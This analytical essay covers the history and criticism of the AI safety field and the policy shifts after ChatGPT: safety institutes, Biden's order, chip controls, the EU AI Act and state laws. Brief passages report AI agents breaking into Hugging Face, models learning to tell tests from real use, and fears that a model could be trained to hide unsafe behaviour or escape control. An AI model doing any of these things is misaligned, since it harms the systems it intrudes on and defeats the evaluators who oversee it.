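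All these reviews judged grants by what their funders had hoped for, so a grant would count as a success if the researcher wrote every paper he promised, even if his work didn't make AI any safer.

### Research or advocacy?

Some people in the field think it funded the wrong activity. They argue that researchers wrote papers and talked privately with companies when somebody needed to persuade the public and its representatives.

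A 2025 count of people working on AI governance in the United States found about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Another estimate put spending on direct advocacy at about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 15% ($8 million to $120 million).

Both estimates come from staff of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 for lack of money, so they had a reason to find advocacy underfunded. But they did not obviously rig the count. They left out their group's own staff of ten because it was about to close, and counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio only to about 3.1. They also left out the many researchers based in Britain. Neither figure describes the 2010s, when the field was much smaller.

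The ratio doesn't prove a mistake, because advocates need researchers to give them something to propose. Suppose the effect of this work depends on the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates, so that each group is useless without the other. The field would then achieve most by splitting its people equally, and the actual split would achieve about two-thirds of that. The loss would be larger if the existing research was already good enough to act on, and smaller if most of it was still too vague to become law.

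Campos and Schiff trace the imbalance to the AI institutes' early presentation of AI risk as a technical problem, which left most people with nothing to do. Climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes early on as social problems, so anybody could join a protest or change what they bought. The chapter contrasts the AI institutes, which mostly kept to private talks, with Henry Spira, an American animal welfare campaigner who combined private talks with public threats. He stayed in contact with employees of companies such as Revlon while running advertisements and demonstrations against those companies until they changed their practices.

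Spira's method would have been hard to copy in 2016. Revlon's customers could switch to another brand, but DeepMind sold almost nothing to the public. Campaigners could have pressured Google, which owned DeepMind, as Google's own employees later did over Project Maven, but they would have been protesting about a danger that did not yet exist.

The main defence of the field's priorities is that early advocates would have lacked both evidence and credibility. Karnofsky feared premature regulation, and funders have also worried that a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a party-political issue or produce a bad law that nobody could repeal. The record gives this defence some support. The Obama White House and the House of Lords committee both heard the arguments about advanced AI and set them aside. The most famous AI system at the time could only play Go, so louder campaigning would probably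 not have changed their minds.

This defence weakens with time. GPT-3 gave advocates something to show legislators in 2020, but the preference for research lasted at least until 2025. Evidence and advocacy can also strengthen each other. Joy Buolamwini's measurements of errors in facial recognition helped campaigners pressure companies, and the campaigns brought her measurements to far more people than a journal would have.

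The campaign against autonomous weapons, the one large public campaign that AI researchers joined in the 2010s, has not won a treaty. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft bills, but a former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much the group had achieved. The former employee also thought that it had hired too quickly and that its own mistakes had probably contributed to its closure.

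### The charge of monoculture

In July 2023 Seth Lazar, an Australian philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, published an editorial in Science called "AI safety on whose terms?" They described AI safety as a near-monoculture and argued that its technical agenda was too narrow. In their view, researchers cannot make a system safe by studying only the system, and must also ask who controls it, who uses it and whom it might harm.

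Campos and Schiff think the charge is partly due to the rationalist movement's influence. They also say that only a minority of the people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research. Campos runs an organisation that works on AI risk, so this is partly an insider's criticism.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the culture more closely in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They studied how its members formed and spread their beliefs through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and concluded that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read on a forum that AI is the most important problem in the world, get career advice from people who agree, and win a grant to write a forecast that others cite on the same forum. Ahmed's team also argued that members spread these ideas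 beyond the community when they go on to work in companies, universities and government.

This describes well how a small group can become influential, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong. Cancer researchers also recruit students, advise them on careers and give each other prizes. The worry is that such a community stops listening to outsiders, and the evidence for that is mixed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, and both top prizes went to writers who challenged common beliefs in the field. One argued that financial markets did not expect advanced AI soon, and the other that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap ahead of efforts to control it. However, Open Philanthropy chose the judges.

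Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations. Because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Navaie was also the only person who assessed the papers, and the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show that alignment researchers are worse than other AI researchers at citing independent checks.

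Some insiders share the concern. One reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement asked why MIRI published its main views on LessWrong rather than in journals if it wanted to persuade decision-makers. Another replied that academic publishing was far too slow. A third pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades.

Sandberg offers a different explanation for the lack of variety at FHI. He says the university's insistence on conventional academic careers practically prevented it from hiring some people from under-represented groups, and that it could hardly ever appoint a senior researcher from another discipline. This may be true, but FHI also chose whom to keep, hiring people for two or three years and offering an extension to only about 30% of them. Sandberg saw this as a way to keep people who truly loved FHI's kind of work, but it could also have favoured people who thought like those already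 there.

### The argument about ideology

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Torres, was much more hostile. The acronym stands for seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Torres had once been a longtermist. The paper argued that these movements descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics and share a dream of creating a utopia through artificial general intelligence. It argued that this dream drives companies to build such systems, while talk of "safety" helps them avoid responsibility for the harm they do to people today. Gebru and Torres wanted engineers to build systems with a defined purpose instead, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

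The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of this argument in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and objecting that it lumped together people with very different politics. A simpler reply is that the origins of a belief don't determine whether it is true, so even a eugenicist could be right that a machine is dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both leading deep learning researchers, became alarmed about advanced AI in 2023 after long careers in mainstream computer science.

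Those replies don't fully answer the claim about companies. According to Ough, Altman called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, and soon afterwards helped found a company to build what Bostrom had warned about. But MIRI comes from the same movements and wants governments to stop that company. Shared ideas can't explain why one person builds advanced AI and another campaigns to ban it. Money and ambition are plausible explanations.

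The quarrel between AI risk institutions and AI ethics researchers was harmful because the two groups could have helped each other. Campos and Schiff point out that the institutions formed close ties with the companies they worried about but few alliances with ethics researchers, who had more reason to support them than the companies did. Each side thought the other was distracting people from the real problem, and personal grievances made the quarrel worse. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, some AI ethics researchers asked why he had not publicly supported Gebru when she lost her job there. Gebru herself had wanted to slow AI down, but that year she criticised FLI's call for a pause because it emphasised extinction.

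### What other AI researchers think

Surveys can test whether the field's concerns have spread beyond its own members. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts ran a survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and, with a much larger sample, in 2023. In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang and five colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. All of these surveys asked whether AI safety research should have a higher priority.

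| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Wanted a higher priority for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's team, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| Zhang's team, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| Grace's team, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| Grace's team, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Nearly all of the increase came before 2020, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. The institutions may deserve some credit, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the Asilomar conference date from those years, but AlphaGo and the first large language models date from then too. The samples also differed, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Suppose 80% of those who care about AI safety would answer "higher priority", compared with 40% of everyone else. If the first group is twice as likely to reply and makes up half of the profession, the survey result will be about 67% when the true figure is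 60%.

These surveys also defined "AI safety" broadly. Grace's team gave examples that ranged from existential risk to making algorithms easier to interpret, so a respondent could support AI safety without sharing MIRI's fears. Concern about AI risk had also spread much further than the reasoning behind it. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resources. Bostrom had made this idea central to his argument more than ten years earlier.

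Zhang's team also asked researchers which organisations they trusted to manage AI in the public interest. Respondents trusted international and scientific bodies most, had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and had little trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. Several members of the team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, though the result did not make their employer look particularly good. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, 55% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. None of these surveys seems to have included a question about FHI or MIRI by name, so they can't show whether other researchers trusted those institutes.

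### Where the accounts meet

Insiders and outsiders agree most clearly that the field depended on too few funders. Campos and Schiff warn that a movement with a handful of rich donors shares their misfortunes, and cite Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose company collapsed in November 2022. FHI's staff had seen him as an exceptionally promising source of funds, and his fraud damaged the reputation of everybody he had supported. MIRI's accounts and the end of the Center for AI Policy are further evidence of this dependence. An organisation that gets most of its money from one funder may have to close if that funder has doubts about it, even if those doubts are unjustified.

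Insiders and outside researchers also agree that the institutions were poor at talking to people unlike their own members. Sandberg says this about FHI's dealings with its university, and Lazar and Nelson make the same criticism of the field's choice of problems. After more than 20 years in which MIRI had mostly addressed technical audiences, its leaders were surprised in 2023 to find that ordinary people understood their warnings.

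MIRI's leaders think technical research failed because alignment is extremely hard and time is short, whereas Lazar and Nelson think it could not have been enough even if it had succeeded. A company could have a system that does exactly what its owners want and still use it to harm other people. Both criticisms could be correct, but they imply different spending. If MIRI is right, more money for social scientists won't help much unless somebody first stops the AI race. On Lazar and Nelson's view, a pause would leave most of the problem unaddressed if the same narrow group used it to finish its mathematics.

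MIRI and its harshest critics, Gebru and Torres, all oppose building artificial general intelligence now, though they have not campaigned together. MIRI wants people to understand it far better first, while Gebru and Torres don't want anybody to build it at all.

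## Why policy moved after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within just over three years, Britain had set up an institute to test AI models, an American president had ordered companies to report on their most powerful systems, and the European Union, California and New York had passed laws covering such systems. MIRI and FHI had warned about advanced AI for much longer with far less effect. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT gives a rough test of why. If the advice stayed much the same and governments began to act on it, the quality of the advice was probably not the main reason it had so little effect before.

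The test is rough because the institutions had also grown richer and better connected by 2022, and governments had started on some of these policies before ChatGPT was released. A theory written down beforehand helps, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result.

### A forecast from 2020

In January 2020, Belfield forecast whether AI researchers would continue to meet the five conditions under which epistemic communities tend to persuade governments.

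He expected the subject to stay uncertain and in the public eye. It would become less novel, but new abilities would keep raising new problems, such as language models that generate fake news. He saw no sign that policymakers were losing interest, so experts would probably keep their access, and he expected the data to improve. He was more worried about the other two conditions. Experts do best early on, while officials are still settling technical details, and he thought the terms of debate would become more fixed and the subject more political. He also couldn't tell whether researchers would stay more united than their opponents, especially about military work. Overall, he thought experts' opportunity to influence policy might be shrinking but was unlikely to disappear.

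Belfield's second theory treated researchers as employees, whose bargaining power depends on how much they can hurt the company by refusing to agree and how well they can withstand a dispute themselves. He considered five factors: the company's products, the rules and institutions of bargaining, how the company does its work, the job market, and the employees' willingness to act together. Google was exposed because it needs the public's goodwill, whereas Palantir, a data company, sells to a few large clients. AI companies also depended on highly skilled staff who were hard to replace. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking out even after they left.

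The job market was the hardest factor to predict. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and universities were training many more. Suppose 20 researchers threaten to leave over a $10 million contract. If each would cost $1 million to replace, the company would lose less by dropping the contract. If new graduates cut that cost to $200,000 each, it would lose less by keeping the contract and letting the researchers leave.

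### The British summit and institute

In March 2023 a British white paper mentioned existential risk only briefly, as high-impact but low-probability. That November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and announced the AI Safety Institute.

Alarm about AI was widespread in the intervening months. Campos and Schiff pick out three events: the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google, and a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a newer non-profit, organised the statement, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. When the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

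TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a Downing Street meeting in May 2023 at which Sunak asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei why they had signed the statement. He also persuaded them to let officials test new models before release. The statement did not become public until 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had heard about it in advance or the magazine's sources have combined two conversations. The government had already announced a taskforce on AI models in April. According to TIME, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, had helped to design it.

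People from the older institutions supplied much of the expertise. Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI and OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. In July 2023 she co-wrote a paper proposing safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Her co-authors included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Shahar Avin of CSER, Miles Brundage, and Jess Whittlestone, who had worked at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge. Whittlestone's think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, presented the paper to the prime minister's advisers.

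The institute tests whether models can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape their makers' control. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper by researchers from DeepMind, GovAI and CSER, had recommended very similar tests that May. The UK government says the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The White House report of 2016 had recommended that officials watch for such advances, but Britain was the first country to hire a large technical staff to do it.

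Belfield said in 2023 that think tanks concerned with existential risk had been lobbying the British government for years, and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. He thought the world had simply got worse. He had little reason to play down his own movement's success, except perhaps to avoid looking like a lobbyist when journalists were asking about its influence.

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that the institute tested 16 models in its first year. The institute can't compel a company to do anything. Officials initially asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused, but officials then found that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, since some researchers feared that a company could use the logs to train a model to hide unsafe behaviour. TIME concluded that the institute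 had not yet proved that its tests made AI systems safer. The institute often kept secret both the results and whether companies had acted on them.

Other governments quickly copied the idea of an AI safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers, and notes that critics worried about how close they were to industry. The American institute had only $10 million for its first full year, while Britain had set aside £100 million. Despite this, the American institute hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety 74 days after announcing its leadership, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. By May 2026 the British institute was becoming a model for other countries, according to The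 Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### Biden's executive order

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and to share the results of their safety tests.

Jason Matheny, the founder of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the main link to an older institution, the large non-profit research organisation RAND. He led White House policy on technology and national security and became head of RAND in July 2022, according to OECD's *Jason Matheny*. VentureBeat reports that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had worked with him in the White House.

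RAND's staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for section 4, according to press reports cited in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The letter also says the executive order contained all six policies Alstott had recommended to Congress about six weeks earlier. This match is limited evidence that his recommendations shaped the order, because if he already knew what was in the drafts, he could have recommended policies that the White House had decided to adopt.

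Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote the letter to attack the order, and parts of it are unreliable. For example, he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although most of its money came from Moskovitz. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but members of his staff could still have helped.

Cruz also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in a year. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, $10.5 million of this came in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, and its uses included a training programme and a centre for research on China. That gift almost certainly came too late to pay for the drafts, although earlier money might have.

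The White House would almost certainly have issued some kind of order even without RAND. Officials had already obtained voluntary pledges from the leading companies in July, and much of the order dealt with civil rights, jobs, consumers and the government's own use of AI. RAND is much more likely to have affected the reporting rules in section 4.

### Chips before ChatGPT

The Biden administration imposed controls on exporting advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the release can't have prompted them.

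CSET's connection to these controls is unusually well documented. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on documents obtained through a freedom of information request, reports that Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from the centre into the White House under a law that lets the government borrow university staff. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. The news site Semafor later called him "one of the key architects" of the controls. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the centre's *AI Chips*, also joined the White House's national security staff.

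Critics see a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which later urged Trump to keep the controls. Buchanan replied that he had obeyed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. In 2022 Anthropic was still a small research company without a public product, so protecting it from Chinese competitors would have been an odd reason for such a large change in trade policy.

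Fear of China's army and economy would probably have produced some controls anyway. Trump had already restricted chip supplies to Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, and the National Security Commission on AI had recommended limits on chipmaking equipment. CSET's former staff more plausibly influenced which chips and machines the controls covered, because choosing them required detailed knowledge that few officials had.

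### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by use, so it had no clear place for models with many uses. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. Member states agreed on a text that covered them on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. They had been negotiating the text for months, so they must have had reasons other than ChatGPT for including these systems, and GPT-3 had already shown what such models could do.

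ChatGPT probably made the final rules in the EU's AI Act stricter. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied publicly to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI systems. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such systems with self-regulation, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral. They failed, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

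The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its maker must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These rules began to apply in August 2025. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control among the risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Anderljung was vice-chair of another. The older institutions therefore helped get general-purpose models into the Act and helped work out what their makers must do.

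### California and New York

California's first frontier AI bill would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it, and Stuart Russell, Hinton and Bengio supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after OpenAI and other companies opposed it. The AI Now Institute complains that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" only 15 months before lobbying against a minor safety provision.

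A year after the veto, Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

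The states mostly turned existing company practice into law. Beth Barnes's team helped Anthropic write the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to manage AI risks in a similar way. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices compulsory.

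This is good evidence that the older institutions' ideas spread. It also makes the laws' effect harder to see, since a company that already publishes a framework can comply without changing much. The laws will matter most if such a company later wants to stop publishing its framework.

### Would public alarm have been enough?

The simplest rival explanation is that ChatGPT frightened people and politicians responded, so governments would have acted even if FHI and FLI had never existed. The timing supports this for the British summit, Biden's order and the state laws. But the explanation doesn't fit the chip controls, and it is a poor fit for the start of Europe's work on general-purpose models.

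The older institutions contributed to the public alarm of 2023, so they deserve some credit for what followed. FLI organised the first of the three events Campos and Schiff describe, and some signatories of the extinction statement had spent years at conferences where ideas about AI risk were common.

China's government also reacted to ChatGPT, but its 2023 rules dealt mainly with what chatbots could say. Alarm about a new technology can therefore lead to very different policies, depending on what officials already care about and who advises them. Japan is a less useful comparison because Araujo and colleagues found that the British process had heavily influenced the safety institute its government founded in February 2024.

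Suppose that without the older institutions, Britain would still have had an 80% chance of creating a new AI body after ChatGPT, and that such a body would have had a 25% chance of testing models for loss of control. The chance of something like the AI Safety Institute would then have been 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. On these invented numbers, the older institutions deserve a fifth of the credit for Britain having a new AI body, but four-fifths of the credit for its having one that tests for loss of control.

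### What governments undid from 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the requirement that developers report on powerful models. In June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The chip controls lasted longer. In May 2025, Trump rescinded a later Biden rule that would have extended limits to most of the world. The Washington Examiner calls this "the rule" restricting chip exports, but the 2022 controls on China stayed. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China some more powerful chips.

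Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ilott and Leung had expected the government to establish the institute in law. The Labour Party had also promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. According to the institute, it survived, with Leung as vice-chair.

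In Europe, a July 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, but left the core duties for general-purpose models in force.

International support also weakened. The United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The expert panel for the 2026 International AI Safety Report includes people nominated by China, India and the European Union, but the United States is not on its published list of countries.

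The subject had become more political, as Belfield had feared. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the funders of AI safety work, naming Open Philanthropy in particular. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns. Some Republicans did share them. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But links to Open Philanthropy, which had helped people like Buchanan into Biden's White House, were a serious handicap in Trump's.

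### Employees after 2020

Belfield's theory of bargaining power looked right in 2018. Besides the protest over Project Maven, Google's staff opposed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that the company later abandoned. Twenty thousand people also walked out over sexual harassment. Two employees complained that fighting one bad project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

The record since then is mixed. OpenAI's employees helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. This showed that they had enormous power over the company, but not that they would use it to support outside control. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks. Belfield had identified companies' secrecy agreements as the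 weakness, and SB 53 now gives some protection to staff who report a catastrophic danger.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

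We would expect this from Belfield's theory, since managers have reason to listen to people they can't easily replace. But OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave executives another strong reason to call for restraint. Private messages between managers and staff might show which reason mattered more. So might a case in which employees asked for something their company had no other reason to do.

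### Why competition limits advisers

Some people think the quality of advice matters much less than the recipient's situation. A company or government can agree with advice and still not follow it. Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause by arguing that stopping alone would help nobody, and a government may likewise fear that restraining its companies would put it behind another country.

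Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in their 2013 FHI paper, *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus care, finishes first, and its level of care is the chance of avoiding disaster.

Suppose one team has an ability of 0.6 and its rival 0.5, both know this, and each thinks the other winning would be as bad as a disaster. The weaker team would take no care at all if that let it win, which gives it a score of 0.5. The stronger team must beat that score, so its level of care can be at most just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster is about 90%. If an adviser persuades only the stronger team to be more careful, the weaker team wins and the danger increases.

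A rule that binds both teams works much better. If each team's level of care must be at least 0.8, the weaker team's best score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The stronger team can raise its level of care to nearly 0.9 and still win, so the risk falls to about 10%.

The model assumes that taking more care always slows development, which isn't true of every safety measure. RLHF, for example, made chatbots both safer and easier to sell. The model also leaves out lawsuits and public anger, which can hurt a careless winner. But it explains why companies that weakened their own safety pledges could sincerely say they wanted everyone to slow down together.

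The record since 2022 partly fits this view. Trump kept the core controls on chip exports to China, which were meant to help the United States compete, and dropped the reporting requirements for American companies. France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules when they had national companies to protect. British officials chose to keep AI companies friendly rather than demand their model weights. Competition makes strict rules harder to pass, but it doesn't determine what each government will do. The European Union still passed its law, and California regulated an industry based largely in the state.

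On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the main American rivals all made the same promises, none should lose much ground to the others by keeping them. But the accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it leaves out Chinese companies. Trump called it "morally binding", three days after saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Gizmodo reported that he named Jay Clayton on 4 October to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

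In the FHI model, a minimum level of care helps only if neither team can go below it. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because a company would then know whether its rivals were keeping their promises.

### Belfield's conditions against the record

| Condition | Expected in 2020 | Record since 2022 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and in the public eye | Yes, though less novel | ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 made it far more prominent | Yes |
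| Experts can reach decision-makers and understand them | Yes | Former staff of the older bodies worked inside both governments; many lost their access in Washington in 2025 | Yes, then partly |
| There are respected data, and experts' aims fit existing institutions | Yes, with better data | Governments now test models themselves, but models increasingly recognise tests | Partly |
| Experts get in at an early or technical stage | Less and less | They helped to design institutes, reporting rules and Europe's code; later fights were openly political | Yes, then less |
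| Experts are credible, and more united than their opponents | Unclear | Eminent scientists joined them, but they disagreed about pauses and about working with companies | Partly |

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed in testing (third row).

Belfield correctly predicted that the policy window would stay open and that politics would narrow it. He did not predict how far it would open first, though he had named language models as one source of new openings. His conditions explain when governments acted better than they explain what governments did. The conditions were about as favourable in Washington in 2023 as in London, yet only London gave its new institute enough money to hire a large staff. They also leave out what the people who have to adopt a policy would give up by doing so, and the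 competition argument is strongest on that point.
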